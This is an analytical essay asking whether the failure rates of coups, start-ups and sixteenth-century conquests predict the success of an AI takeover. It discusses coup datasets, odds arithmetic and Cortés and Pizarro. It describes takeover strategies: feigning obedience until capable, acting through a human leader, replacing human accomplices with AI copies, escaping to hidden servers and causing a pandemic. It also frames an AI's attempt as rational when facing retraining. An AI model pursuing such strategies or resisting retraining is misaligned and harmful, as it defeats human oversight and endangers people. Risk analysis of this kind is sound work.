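# What the failure rates of coups, firms, projects and species say about an AI's chance of taking over

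## The argument from failure rates and what it would have to show

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which one or more AI systems gain lasting control over humanity against its will. People who worry about this usually have in mind a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Many also assume a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. No AI has ever taken over the world, so there is no track record from which to calculate how often such attempts succeed. Some people look instead at the success rates of other ambitious undertakings, such as coups, conquests, new companies, large construction projects, species arriving in new habitats, and the long tasks that users give AI agents. Most firms close, about half of coup attempts fail, and few large projects go to plan. From figures like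 these, they conclude that an AI's bid for power would probably fail too.

Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Taking over the world is an ambitious plan, and people would resist it.
2. Most ambitious plans that meet resistance fail.
3. A misaligned AI's takeover attempt belongs with those plans.
4. So a misaligned AI's attempt would probably fail.

Hardly anyone disputes that humans would fight back against an AI takeover. In *The bullseye framework*, a case against expecting AI doom, a computational physicist who writes as titotal says that "defeating all of humanity combined is not an easy task." Humans hold the resources, can wage war without electricity or the internet, and can delete an AI at any time before it openly rebels. titotal also gives a reason why a plan of this size would go wrong. Some steps would involve problems that are too large to calculate exactly, or that have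 too much information missing, such as guessing someone's password on the first try from a chat log. The AI could get through these steps only by trial and error, which takes time, produces mistakes and gives people a chance to notice.

Titotal comes closest to inferring an AI's prospects from past cases in a rule of thumb about flaws. All complex software has bugs, and all humans and animals have mental flaws, so "the default assumption should be that the property applies to AGI as well" (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI that can do any mental task a person can). This rule doesn't show that a takeover attempt would fail, since every conqueror in history had flaws and some still won.

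Despite its title, Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?* is mostly a defence of taking AI risk seriously. It argues that speed, memory and better planning would make an AI dangerous enough even without advanced nanotechnology, runaway self-improvement or superhuman persuasion. A sceptic can still use its point about luck and circumstance. Hitler's rise took unusual skill, but it also depended on existing national anger, and blunders or a better move by an opponent could have ended it. Nintil adds that no amount of oratory would have persuaded the Germans of that time that paperclips were the only thing worth making. The essay also holds that the odds in a conflict between AI and humanity "are not fixed", and that better defences could lower the AI's chances.

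### Forecasting from past cases

Suppose a friend borrows a book and promises to return it by Friday. Of the last ten books this friend borrowed, two came back on time. Those ten loans are the reference class, the group of past cases used to judge the new one. The base rate is how often the outcome occurred in that group, here 20 percent. Taking the outside view means using the base rate as the forecast, which gives a 20 percent chance of getting the book back by Friday. Taking the inside view means forecasting from the details of this loan, such as that the book is short and the friend is coming to dinner on Thursday.

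Suppose the same friend returns nine library books in ten on time, because the library charges fines. If the owner of the borrowed book has also threatened a fine, it is unclear which record applies. The answer depends on which loans resemble this one, and counting more loans will not settle that. The premise that an AI's attempt "belongs with" coups and start-ups raises the same difficulty, and most of the dispute over failure rates and AI is about the right reference class.

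The standard reply to the argument is that a superintelligence doesn't belong in any class of human efforts, because it would find plans that humans cannot. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares illustrate this with chess on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, on a page headed *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* An ordinary player facing Stockfish, a chess program stronger than any human, cannot predict its moves but can easily predict that it will win. They hold that, likewise, the smarter an AI is, the harder it is to foresee its steps and the easier it is to foresee that it will reach its goal. Some critics of the book accept much of this. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, an unfriendly review in The Argument, grants that a superintelligence with long-term goals and no particular wish for humans to live "could probably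 kill us".

The chess comparison has two weaknesses. First, people are confident in Stockfish because it has already beaten humans in a great many games, so the forecast is an outside view with an excellent reference class. There is no such record for world takeover. Second, Stockfish starts with the same pieces as its opponent. It would lose to a weaker player if it started with few enough pieces, and according to titotal, an AI would start against people who have almost all of them.

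Nintil also challenges the reply by questioning Vingean uncertainty, the idea, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, that one can be sure a very intelligent system will reach its goal without knowing how. A common illustration is that nobody in the tenth century, asked to list ways of cooling a room, would have thought of air conditioning. Nintil answers that tenth-century people did not know the relevant physics, whereas people today roughly do, so they can foresee the broad steps of an AI's plan (getting resources, protecting itself, hacking, bribing, giving orders to humans) even if they cannot foresee the details. Nintil makes an exception for computer code and games, where a system can precisely simulate the consequences of its actions, and expects AIs to come up with cyberattacks that nobody has imagined. It does not extend this exception to scenarios like starting a civil war in Brazil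 by throwing a cupcake at a puppy, an example it quotes from another writer. If that distinction holds, the surprise that the reply relies on would be large in some parts of a takeover and modest in others.

### Trying, succeeding, and ever succeeding

People in this debate tend to conflate three probabilities: that an AI tries to take over, that a given attempt succeeds, and that any attempt by any AI ever succeeds. *AI takeover*, by PauseAI, a campaign group that opposes building superintelligence, separates the first two. One of its premises is that some superintelligence will attempt a takeover, and another is that such an attempt would probably succeed.

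Failure rates are direct evidence only about how likely an attempt is to succeed. A list of coups shows what share of launched coups worked, but not how many officers considered one and decided against it, or whether an AI would want power at all. The chance of success does affect whether an attempt is made, because an actor that can judge its prospects will tend to hold back when they are poor. AISafety.info's *AI can win a conflict against us* describes this pattern for an AI that has worked out that controlling the world would serve its aims. Such an AI might simply obey while it is weak, trade when it is roughly as powerful as humans, and try to seize control once it is sufficiently capable.

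The chance that some try ever succeeds depends on how many tries there are. If each has the same chance p of success and no try affects the others, then the chance that at least one of n tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a 5 percent chance of success, a single attempt will very probably fail. But the chance that at least one of twenty independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 percent. So a sceptic who correctly expects any particular attempt to fail could still be wrong to feel safe.

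titotal's best-known claim in the essay needs reading with this in mind. Arguments for doom often picture the space of all possible AIs and observe that few of them would share human values. titotal replies that few of them could conquer the world either, and offers eight billion examples of general intelligences that cannot: human beings. Sorting AIs both by whether they want to take over and by whether they could gives four outcomes. An AI that neither wants to nor could is a "flawed tool", and one that could but does not want to is a "friendly superman". One that wants to and cannot is a "warning shot", a failed attack that alerts people to the danger without defeating them. Only an AI with both the motive and the ability brings human extinction or enslavement.

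Developers do not pick AIs at random, though this claim would be hard to fault if they did. titotal makes the same objection to the doom argument, pointing out that companies deliberately build AIs to have acceptable values. The objection also applies to abilities, since companies deliberately build AIs to be capable. One commenter under the essay lists strategic planning, cybersecurity, running large organisations and getting humans to do things as skills that firms will want to train into their systems, and most of these would be useful in a takeover. Even if nearly every AI is too weak to win, the danger comes from the strongest one that tries, which may be nothing like the typical one.

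Another commenter develops this point about time, arguing that one AI's defeat would not end the risk because people would go on to build more capable ones. titotal answers that the defeat would make the next attacker's task harder. If a rogue AI killed ten million people before humans stopped it, regulation, monitoring and safety research would all increase. There might also be a thousand equally powerful safe AIs ready to stop each rogue one, in which case making them all more powerful would not help the rogue.

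Both describe a p that changes from one try to the next, and the total risk depends heavily on whether it rises or falls. In an invented example, the first attempt again has a 5 percent chance of success. If every failure halves the chance of the next attempt, the chance that at least one succeeds stays just under 10 percent no matter how many AIs try. If the attackers improve faster than the defences and the chance doubles each time, to 10, 20, 40 and then 80 percent, the total reaches 92 percent after five tries. The failure rate for first attempts is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to determine which one applies.

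### From a base rate to an estimate for one case

A base rate is a starting point, and Bayes' rule gives the standard way to move from it when there is something particular to say about the new case. The rule is easiest to use with odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, or p/(1 − p). In that form it reads:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

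The likelihood ratio compares how common the evidence is among successes with how common it is among failures. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 past attempts of some kind succeeded. The base rate is 5 percent, and the odds are 50 to 950, or 1 to 19. Suppose that the attackers had much better intelligence about their enemy in 60 percent of the successes and 12 percent of the failures. The likelihood ratio is 60/12, or 5. For a new attacker with that advantage, multiplying the odds by 5 gives 5 to 19, a chance of about 21 percent. Counting directly gives the same answer, since 30 successful attackers and 114 unsuccessful ones had the advantage, and 30 out of 144 is about 21 percent.

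The 5 in this example is an odds multiplier, the factor by which an advantage multiplies the odds of success. It raises a base rate of 50 percent to 83 percent, but a base rate of one in a thousand only to about half a percent. An AI's advantages would need to multiply the odds by 19 to raise a 5 percent base rate to an even chance, and by 999 if the base rate were one in a thousand.

Anyone who relies on failure rates has to argue that superintelligence would multiply the odds of success by a small enough factor to leave them low, and anyone who dismisses the rates has to argue that the factor is large enough to outweigh them. Saying that an AI would be "much smarter than us" supports neither position without an estimate of that factor. No past plotter or founder had so large an advantage, so any estimate involves extrapolating from smaller gaps. An estimate could also count the same advantage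 several times. Thinking faster, remembering more and planning better overlap, so multiplying the odds separately for each would overstate their combined effect.

### What to ask of each record

How much a set of past cases can contribute to the argument depends on what counts as an attempt, what counts as success, who chose to try, and whether more capable actors did better.

The success rate per attempt is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts launched. It leaves out plans that the plotters dropped or that someone caught beforehand. If a researcher also counts plots that the police broke up in advance, the success rate falls even though the events are the same. Researchers would likewise have to choose whether to count an AI that its developers shut down while it was still quietly gathering resources.

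People do not launch coups or companies at random. If they go ahead mainly when their prospects look good, the record makes such ventures look easier than they would be for an average officer or employee. This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises when the cases counted are not a random sample of those that matter. It can also make ventures look harder than they would be for an average person, if rash people go first. *Will an overconfident AGI mistakenly expect to conquer the world?* describes a future with many competing AIs of uneven judgement, in which one that wrongly believes it can win acts before any that really could. titotal's own simple models also produce some premature rebellions. Someone replying to the post doubts that the effect would be strong, because it would depend on whether there are five such AIs or five hundred, and because training tends to weed out AIs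 that misjudge their own chances, for instance when they lose money on the stock market.

Comparing how well more and less able actors did is the closest the record comes to measuring the odds multiplier, but the result depends on whose ability is measured. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* attributes human power mostly to shared knowledge and coordination, and much less to individual intelligence. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann, one of the cleverest scientists of the century, working on it. A comparison of bright and average founders may therefore be weak evidence about an AI that works as thousands of coordinated copies. AI Impacts guesses that AIs would be better than humans at absorbing shared knowledge and at coordinating.

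Success means something different in almost every record. A firm may count as successful if it is still trading after some years, a project if it finishes on time and on budget, and a species if it establishes a lasting population. Scholars who count coups commonly require the plotters to hold power for at least seven days. A general who loses power after two weeks has succeeded by that standard, but an AI that controlled the world for only two weeks would have failed to take over, since a takeover means lasting control.

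## Coups: about half of attempts succeed, and why

Coups resemble an AI takeover more closely than most other human ventures do, because a small group tries to take control of something much bigger than itself, against resistance, and keeps its plan secret for as long as it can. About half of coup attempts succeed, so they offer little support for expecting an AI to fail.

*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) gives a count that has become standard among political scientists. An attempt must be illegal and overt, come from the military or another elite within the state, and aim to remove the chief executive. It succeeds if the perpetrators hold power for at least seven days. By these definitions, 227 of 457 attempts succeeded, or 49.7 percent. The rate was similar in every region that had many coups, from 46 percent in the Middle East to 56 percent in Asia.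 Europe had only 12 attempts, of which 4 succeeded.

The seven-day rule counts cases such as the 1991 Soviet coup as failures, because the plotters removed Mikhail Gorbachev for only three days. Powell and Thyne admit that a week is somewhat arbitrary. They considered asking instead whether the plotters had installed a government of their choice, but that requires knowing what the plotters wanted. After the 2005 coup in Mauritania, for example, the coup's leaders held elections and banned members of the military from running.

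### How the denominator moves the rate

Powell and Thyne merged fourteen earlier lists into 1,259 alleged coups and rejected 809 of them. For 171, they could find no evidence that anything had happened. Another 153 were fighting by rebels, which they treat as civil war. In 167 more, nobody had openly tried to take power. Most of these were plots and rumours, such as an alleged plot in Haiti in October 2000 that ended with the arrest of eight senior police officers, who may or may not have gone ahead with it.

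They left plots out because large news outlets often miss them and governments have an incentive to invent them as an excuse for repression. Both reasons are sensible for a historian, but if all 167 events had been real plots, counting them as failures would lower the success rate from 50 to 36 percent.

The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, at the University of Illinois, keeps a broader list. Version 2.2.2 covers 1945 to early 2026 and contains 472 "realized" coups, 408 attempted coups and 281 conspiracies. *Cline Center Coup d'État Project Dataset* (Peyton, Bajjalieh, Shalmon and colleagues, 2023), which describes an earlier version, defines a realized coup as one that succeeded, an attempted coup as one that was launched but failed, and a conspiracy as a plot that was stopped before it began. The list also includes popular revolts and "auto coups", in which a sitting leader illegally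 seizes more power. Powell and Thyne exclude both. Including auto coups may well raise the success rate, because a president who already commands the army has an easier task than a colonel who has to take it over.

The two lists also differ in which events they include. The Cline Center added 94 events in version 2.2.0, 66 of them from the cases that Powell and Thyne had discarded.

| What counts as a try | Successes | Tries | Success rate |
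|---|---|---|---|
| Overt attempts, Powell and Thyne | 227 | 457 | 50% |
| The same, plus the 167 events with no overt attempt | 227 | 624 | 36% |
| Launched coups, Cline Center | 472 | 880 | 54% |
| The same, plus conspiracies | 472 | 1,161 | 41% |

Even the largest count leaves out plots that outsiders never discovered. If there was one such failed plot for each of the Cline Center's 1,161 events, including them would lower the success rate to 20 percent. Because the real number is unknown, nobody knows how often people who start planning a coup end up in power.

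The rate for launched coups is the natural comparison for whether an AI's open bid for power would succeed. The lower rates are closer to the chance that an AI that has begun to plot will end up in control, since its developers might stop it before it makes that bid.

Sources broadly agree that about half of launched coups succeed. *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) compares six datasets, and its figures imply success rates of 40 to 51 percent. The numbers are still changing a little. In August 2026 Powell and Thyne provisionally added an attempt in Niger to their data and announced that substantial revisions would follow.

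### Joining the side that will win

Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* (2014) offers an explanation of why some coup attempts succeed and others fail, based on statistics for 1950 to 2000 and interviews with officers who lived through coups in Ghana. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach 2017) contrasts it with two older views. One, associated with the strategist Edward Luttwak, treats a coup as a battle that the more skilful and better-armed side wins. The other treats it as a kind of violent election among the powerful, in which each officer backs the side he agrees with.

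Singh thinks a coup is a coordination game, in which each person does best by doing what most of the others do. A battalion commander who hears on the radio that the army has removed the president could be imprisoned or killed for resisting a coup that succeeds or for joining one that fails. The commander therefore needs to know what the other commanders will do, and they are all wondering the same thing. Many of the Ghanaian officers told Singh that their politics had little to do with their decision. They sided with the likely winner to protect their careers and their soldiers' lives.

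This explains why plotters rush to seize radio and television stations. Singh thinks the best use of a broadcast is to announce that the coup has already won and that everyone important has joined, whether or not this is true. Singh calls this "making a fact", according to *Seizing Power*, Sutton's (2016) review of the book. In Moscow in 1991, the plotters had far more force than Boris Yeltsin's supporters, but Yeltsin's side convinced the public and the army that the plotters were feeble old men whose troops were deserting them. The plotters came to doubt that their soldiers would obey, and called off their attack on the parliament.

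*Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (Baker, Eltokhy and Guo, 2026) models this kind of reasoning mathematically. Let θ be the share of potential participants who must join for the coup to succeed. If θ is zero or less, the government falls whatever anyone does, and if θ is more than one, no coup can succeed. In between, the outcome depends on how many people join. Each participant gains b if the coup succeeds and loses k if it fails, while those who stay out gain and lose nothing.

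Everyone has a slightly different impression of how strong the government is. Consider the simplest case, in which these impressions are almost exactly right. Someone who is right on the fence about joining cannot tell whether most others are a little more hopeful or a little less, and so has to treat every turnout from nobody to everybody as equally likely. From that person's point of view, the chance that turnout reaches θ is 1 − θ. Joining and staying out are equally attractive when

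(1 − θ) × b = θ × k, or θ = b/(b + k)

All the potential rebels join if the government is weaker than the cutoff, and none join if it is stronger. If they stand to gain as much as they stand to lose, the cutoff is 50 percent. A government that would fall only if 60 percent joined therefore survives, even though all the potential rebels would have been better off acting together. If the gain is nine times the loss, the cutoff rises to 90 percent and the same government falls. Whether a government survives can therefore depend on what people expect to gain or lose, even if neither side's weapons change.

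### Insiders and outsiders

If a coup's success depends on making others believe it will succeed, coups led by influential people should succeed more often. Singh found that coups led by generals succeed most often, followed by those led by colonels and majors, then those led by junior officers or enlisted men. He attributes this to the influence and connections that come with rank.

Albrecht and colleagues distinguish elite officers from combat officers by political position. Elite officers are already part of the political leadership, such as defence ministers, chiefs of staff and members of a ruling junta, and everyone else is a combat officer. They class Gamal Abdel Nasser's 1952 coup in Egypt as a combat officers' coup, although a general took part, because Nasser was then a political outsider. They class his 1954 coup as an elite coup because he had joined the ruling junta by then.

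Between 1950 and 2017, elite officers succeeded in 76.4 percent of their coup attempts and combat officers in 29 percent, where success means holding power for ten days. The odds of success for elite officers, who are insiders, were about eight times those for combat officers, a difference comparable to what greater skill might achieve. The overall success rate of about one half is an average of these two rates, so it would change if the mix of plotters changed. Combat officers led about 60 percent of the attempts in the dataset.

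The gap matters for the comparison with AI because it is unclear which group an AI would resemble. A system that people use mainly for writing code has no position in any government. One that ministries rely on for intelligence assessments, or that an army uses to direct its drones, would start in a position much closer to a chief of staff's. The rates suggest that an AI's chance of success would depend heavily on how much authority people had already given it.

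Wide support also goes with success, though the evidence is weaker than it looks. Baker and colleagues divided 839 cases from the Cline Center's data, each a country and a year with coup activity, by how many people seem to have taken part:

- None of the 198 conspiracies succeeded.
- Of the 82 popular coups, 71 did, or 87 percent.
- Of the remaining 559, 305 did, or 55 percent.

Conspiracies are counted as attacks with few participants. But the Cline Center uses the label "conspiracy" for plots stopped before they started, so their success rate is zero by definition and isn't evidence about small groups. The difference between 87 and 55 percent does not have this problem, but crowds may come out because a government is already collapsing, in which case the crowd did not cause the success.

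### Objections to Singh's account

Reviewers have accepted much of Singh's argument but disputed how far it goes. Sutton points out that the statistical support consists of two correlations: coups succeed more often when their leaders have high rank and when earlier coups in the country succeeded. The advantage of rank could come from force, since a general commands more troops than a captain.

In The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, Beth Rabinowitz questions one of Singh's cases. Singh says a failed coup in Ghana in 1967 nearly succeeded because the plotters controlled the messages. But by his own account, it ended when loyal mid-level officers confronted the plotters and arrested them, so loyalty seems to have mattered more than messaging there. Rabinowitz also suggests that a government's unpopularity may come first, since people need some reason to believe the plotters' announcement.

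Orbach objects that Singh's sample starts in 1950, which leaves out the coups of interwar Europe, China and Japan, and that seven of the eight cases Singh studied closely are from Ghana. Orbach then uses two of the missing cases to argue that ideology matters. In the German plot of July 1944, both sides assumed that soldiers would not act against Hitler while he was alive. Once it was clear that he had survived the bomb, the plotters could no longer credibly claim that the whole army was behind them. In Tokyo in February 1936, junior officers seized part of the city, and for several hours some undecided officers leaned towards them. The rebels' remaining support disappeared after the emperor ordered the army to put the revolt down, because almost everyone in the army regarded his word as final.

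These cases fit the coordination theory better than Orbach allows. Officers in Berlin and Tokyo were still working out who would win, and they used ideology to predict what their colleagues would do. But the cases do show that plotters can't make people believe a story unless it fits what everyone already takes for granted.

Orbach's example from Turkey is harder for Singh to explain. In 2016 the plotters captured a major television station and broadcast to the nation, much as Singh would have advised. But they had failed to kill President Erdoğan, who spoke to the country through an aide's iPhone, and crowds surrounded the tanks. The coup failed because the plotters could not silence him. Orbach concludes that nobody can monopolise the news in a modern country, and that future plotters will have to win while their opponents can still speak to the public. An AI that tried to win by flooding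 a country with forged broadcasts could have the same problem, since forgeries would not stop its opponents from speaking.

### When an attempt is worth making

People choose whether to launch a coup, and the choice affects how often coups succeed. Suppose that a plotter gains V from success and loses L from failure, and that doing nothing leaves things as they are. With a chance of success p, an attempt has the expected value

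p × V − (1 − p) × L

This is positive when p × (V + L) is greater than L, so the plotter should try when

p > L/(V + L)

The right-hand side is the attempt threshold, the chance of success above which trying is better than not trying. If the gain from success equals the loss from failure (V = L), the threshold is 50 percent. If the gain is nine times the loss (V = 9L), it falls to 10 percent. Baker and colleagues derive the same expression for the undecided person in their model.

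The threshold falls if doing nothing is also dangerous. Idi Amin staged his 1971 coup in Uganda while President Obote was trying to remove him from his command. If staying quiet carries an expected loss of D, the plotter should try when p is above (L − D)/(V + L). With V = L and D at 60 percent of L, a 20 percent chance of success is enough. An AI that expected its developers to retrain or replace it would be in a similar position.

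*Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* (Zhu 2024) uses the basic formula to explain why about half of coups succeed. A plotter could gain control of a country but may die if the coup fails. Zhu treats the gain and the loss as roughly equal because neither can be measured, so a coup is worth attempting only if its chance of success is above 50 percent. In the updated Powell and Thyne data that Zhu uses, 245 of 491 attempts succeeded, or 49.9 percent. Attempts occur in only about 4 percent of country-years (one country observed for one year), which Zhu takes as a sign that plotters are highly selective.

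This explanation is incomplete because the threshold is the lowest chance plotters will accept, while the success rate is an average. If plotters refused anything below 50 percent and their chances were spread evenly between 50 and 100 percent, about 75 percent of coups would succeed. A success rate close to the threshold means that hardly any plotters had a much better chance than they needed, or that plotters tend to overestimate their chances.

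*When Coups Win* (Capozza, 2026) suggests that plotters watch their prospects and move "at the first moment" that success looks likely enough to justify the risk of hanging. If prospects improve gradually and plotters wait no longer than they have to, nearly every attempt happens when the chance of success is just above that threshold. The success rate would then be about L/(V + L), where V is what plotters gain if they succeed and L is what they lose if they fail. It would therefore measure the plotters' risks and rewards rather than the strength of the governments.

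On this theory, a government that becomes harder to overthrow should face fewer attempts, but those attempts should succeed about as often as before. That is roughly what happened. Coups became much less common after the 1960s, yet Baker and colleagues find that the success rate stayed fairly steady. In Powell and Thyne's data the rate varied more, falling from about 1980 to 2000, and then 12 of 18 attempts succeeded from 2003 on. But if the true chance of success were one half, 12 or more successes in 18 attempts would happen about 12 percent of the time, so the recent rise may be luck.

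The difference between elite and combat officers can also fit Capozza's theory. If each group strikes as soon as its chance of success passes its threshold, a 76 percent success rate means that elite officers stand to lose about three times what they could gain, which is believable for a defence minister, who already has a comfortable life. A rate of 29 percent means that combat officers could gain about two and a half times what they would lose. Singh would say that elite officers win more because they are better placed to win, but under Capozza's theory they may win more because they wait for better odds. The success rates alone cannot distinguish these explanations.

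Capozza also holds that the actors with the least firepower have the highest success rate, which counts against Sutton's suggestion that generals win by force. In Capozza's model, influence over the outcome comes from arms, command and closeness to the centre of power, and extra people add nothing: "a mass mob is not a small coup". The claim about extra people is hard to reconcile with the high success rate of popular coups in Baker and colleagues' data, unless the crowds were joining coups that were about to succeed anyway.

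The record of individual countries is a bigger difficulty. In Zhu's table, all 13 attempts in Venezuela failed, while 9 of 13 in Haiti succeeded. If every Venezuelan plotter had waited for an even chance, the probability of 13 straight failures would be 1 in 8,192, which would be surprising even among a hundred countries. Venezuelan plotters may have had unusually little to lose, or may have repeatedly misjudged their chances. Or the government may have been good at defeating coups, in which case its strength did affect the success rate.

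If Capozza's argument is even partly correct, coups are less useful as a base rate for AI takeover. The success rate of one half would then largely reflect what kind of person attempts a coup and what they have at stake. It would apply to an AI only if the AI had similar stakes and judged its chances about as well as coup plotters do.

### Doing without human cooperation

When coups fail, it is often because the plotters depend on other people. Zhu describes three handicaps. Plotters have to keep their group small to avoid leaks, so they cannot recruit openly. They do not know how other powerful factions will react. They also cannot fully trust one another, because betraying the plot to the government is often safer than going through with it.

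People who worry about AI-assisted power grabs reply that an AI workforce could remove the need for this cooperation. If thousands of copies of one AI ran the drones, the supply lines and the government offices, no copy would need to be convinced that the coup was winning before joining it. None would have a family to protect or a reward to collect for informing. A human leader would have the same advantage if the AI systems obeyed only that leader. In Baker and colleagues' model, the share of people who have to join would drop towards zero, and at zero the government falls no matter what anyone else decides.

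The strength of this reply depends on how much of a country's security forces and administration AI systems run at the time. Replacing a few dozen conspirators with software solves the problem of leaks, but where soldiers still carry the weapons, the plotter still can't be sure what the army will do. An AI would also face a different problem in keeping its plans secret, because developers can search its records and test copies of it in ways that no government can with its generals.

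Coups often involve little bloodshed because both sides want to govern the same country and neither wants to wreck it. Officers who back the loser can usually surrender, and many expect to carry on much as before under the new government, so they give in quickly once one side appears to be winning. An AI that meant to take control from all of humanity would lose this advantage. People would have far less reason to join it, so it might have to win the kind of battle that coup plotters usually avoid. It would also need to take more than one country. Three independent coups, each with an even chance, would all succeed only one time in eight, although control of the first country could make the others easier.

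A misaligned AI could try to keep the plotters' advantage by acting through a human leader. Officers would then think they were choosing between two ordinary governments, and might side with the likely winner, as officers have in past coups. But the AI would then need people to cooperate, starting with the leader, who would have to be either deceived about its aims or willing to go along with them.

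## Conquests and takeovers by small forces

Unlike coup plotters, who usually come from the army or government they are trying to control, conquerors come from outside, and the people they attack may know almost nothing about them. Writers on AI often cite conquests for this reason, especially those of the early sixteenth century. In AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues that three commanders from Spain and Portugal took control of huge regions within a few years. Their technology was only somewhat better than their opponents', and they were often fighting their own countrymen at the same time.

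Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and had overthrown the Aztec empire by 1521. Francisco Pizarro entered the larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, took its emperor hostage at a meeting, and ruled through him and later through puppet emperors. Afonso de Albuquerque set out to seize the ports that controlled Indian Ocean trade, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers. In several battles his enemies had more cannon than he did.

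Kokotajlo was answering people who think an AI could take over only if it were stronger than the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo's later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, describes conquest as a largely diplomatic process. A conqueror gets people to obey by seeming a better choice than the rival rulers, and each victory brings allies for the next battle. This resembles Singh's account of coups, except that the conqueror starts with far less. If Kokotajlo is right, the two sides' starting resources are a poor predictor of who will win.

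### Cortés in Mexico

Cortés arrived with 13 horses and a few cannon, and destroyed his ships so that his men could not retreat. He then headed for the capital, Tenochtitlan, an island city of more than 200,000 people. On the way, he fought some local groups and allied with others who resented Aztec rule. The emperor, Moctezuma, received him warily. Cortés then took Moctezuma prisoner in his own palace and tried to govern through him.

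The expedition was illegal, and the governor of Cuba sent a force about twice the size under Pánfilo de Narváez to arrest Cortés. Cortés left 200 men in the capital, surprised Narváez near the coast, beat him and recruited the survivors. When he got back, the city was turning against the Spaniards. In the summer of 1520 they fought their way out at night with heavy losses, and took refuge in Tlaxcala, a city hostile to the Aztecs. Smallpox then swept through the region.

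Cortés returned in May 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards, 16 cannon, 13 boats and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies. The Aztecs, who had 400 boats and between 80,000 and 300,000 warriors, lost the city that August.

By then the force was no longer small, and only about 1 percent of it was Spanish. In the discussion of Kokotajlo's talk, one reader objects that the local peoples were hostile to one another and looking for allies, rather than a single group for the Spaniards to conquer. For years afterwards, the Spaniards left local elites in place and collected tribute through the existing system. On this view, the Tlaxcalans and others won a Mexican war, and the Spaniards ended up leading the winning coalition.

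The remaining question, and the one that matters most for AI, is why the Spaniards won. The AI Impacts essay describes a hypothetical war between people with AI advisers and people without them. The side with advisers wins, and by the end the advisers have somehow become the real rulers.

Technology helped the Spanish, though people disagree about how much. Their guns took two minutes to reload, so they mostly fought with swords, and many swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good. But the Aztecs had no steel weapons and had never seen a horse, and European infantry had needed centuries to learn how to stop a cavalry charge.

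Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors with the same equipment would have conquered Mexico, and concludes that the Spaniards must also have had better strategy and diplomacy. He attributes this to experience, since Spain had already conquered the Canary Islands, Pizarro could copy Cortés, and the Portuguese had been seizing African ports for a century. But 500 local warriors would have belonged to one of the existing factions, and the other factions might have trusted them less than they trusted strangers, which weakens the thought experiment.

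An AI might share several of these advantages. Better software for drones, missile defence, hacking and propaganda could give it an edge without any new kind of weapon, and it could offer rival governments help against each other. It would have read about every recorded conquest but would have no practice at conquering, and Kokotajlo can only suggest that intelligence might make up for the lack of practice.

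Cortés relied throughout on a home that his enemies could not reach, an advantage an AI would lack. The Aztecs could not attack Cuba or Spain, and he had somewhere to recover after his disastrous defeat in 1520. An AI runs on computers inside the countries it would be fighting. Unless it had already copied itself to places its opponents could not find, it might not survive a similar defeat.

### The dispute over smallpox

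In a comment on the AI Impacts essay, Matthew Barnett argues that disease was the main reason Europeans could conquer the Americas. By some estimates, Old World diseases eventually killed 90 to 95 percent of the native population. Europeans could not conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century, although many African societies had no better technology than the Aztecs or Incas. Barnett argues that this was because Africans were already immune to the diseases Europeans carried.

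Kokotajlo answers that disease played no part in Afonso's victories, and that it changes the result in America less than it seems to. If a small force with modest advantages defeated a society 10,000 times its size, but disease had already removed 90 percent of that society's strength, then the force in effect defeated a society 1,000 times its size, which is still remarkable. He adds that smallpox had killed closer to half the population at the time of the conquests, and that later epidemics raised the total. The Black Death was comparable, and he doubts that it let small bands of adventurers take over European governments.

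Barnett thinks this arithmetic understates the damage, because a state that loses nine people in ten to an epidemic can lose far more than nine tenths of its power. The deaths can destroy the chain of command, leaving the survivors unable to act together, and many of them are sick, blind or nursing relatives. The two men disagree about whether power shrinks in proportion to population or collapses when people can no longer coordinate.

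Kokotajlo first limited the essay's conclusion to times of chaos and disruption, then withdrew that caveat after reading three history books. One of his reasons is that Cortés had seized the emperor and won over the Tlaxcalans before smallpox reached the Aztecs. That is true, but the Aztecs then drove Cortés out of their capital, and he took it for good only after the epidemic. In Peru, smallpox had killed the emperor and his heir before Pizarro arrived, and their deaths set off a civil war between two of the emperor's surviving sons. Afonso had no epidemic to help him, but he captured ports rather than whole empires. So none of the three cases shows a small force taking an entire empire without the help of disease.

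Cortés did not plan the epidemic, and an AI could not count on similar luck. But it could try to cause a pandemic itself, and it would be even safer from the disease than the Spaniards were. Barnett thinks people should study this danger separately, since it does not depend on conquerors having better strategy.

### The expeditions that failed

Kokotajlo denies that he chose his cases to suit his argument. He argues that three such victories by people from one small region within about thirty years are unlikely to be luck. He also predicted from Cortés and Pizarro that he would find a similar story elsewhere, and then found Afonso. This was a fair test of whether other successes existed, but it would not have turned up failures.

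When someone at the talk asked about failures, Kokotajlo guessed off the cuff that half a dozen to a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and died of starvation or something similar. Combined with the two successes in the Americas, that would give a success rate of 14 to 25 percent.

Some of the failures involved the same people and places. In 1517, two years before Cortés, Francisco Hernández de Córdoba landed in Yucatán with about a hundred men. Maya warriors killed dozens of them, and Hernández died of his wounds. Narváez, whom Cortés had beaten in 1520, led an expedition to Florida in 1528. He marched about 300 men inland, lost contact with his ships and found no rich city to capture. The survivors built boats to escape, but most of them drowned, starved or died of disease. Four men reached Spanish Mexico in 1536. Hernando de Soto led about 600 men through what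 is now the south-eastern United States from 1539, and he and about half of his men died.

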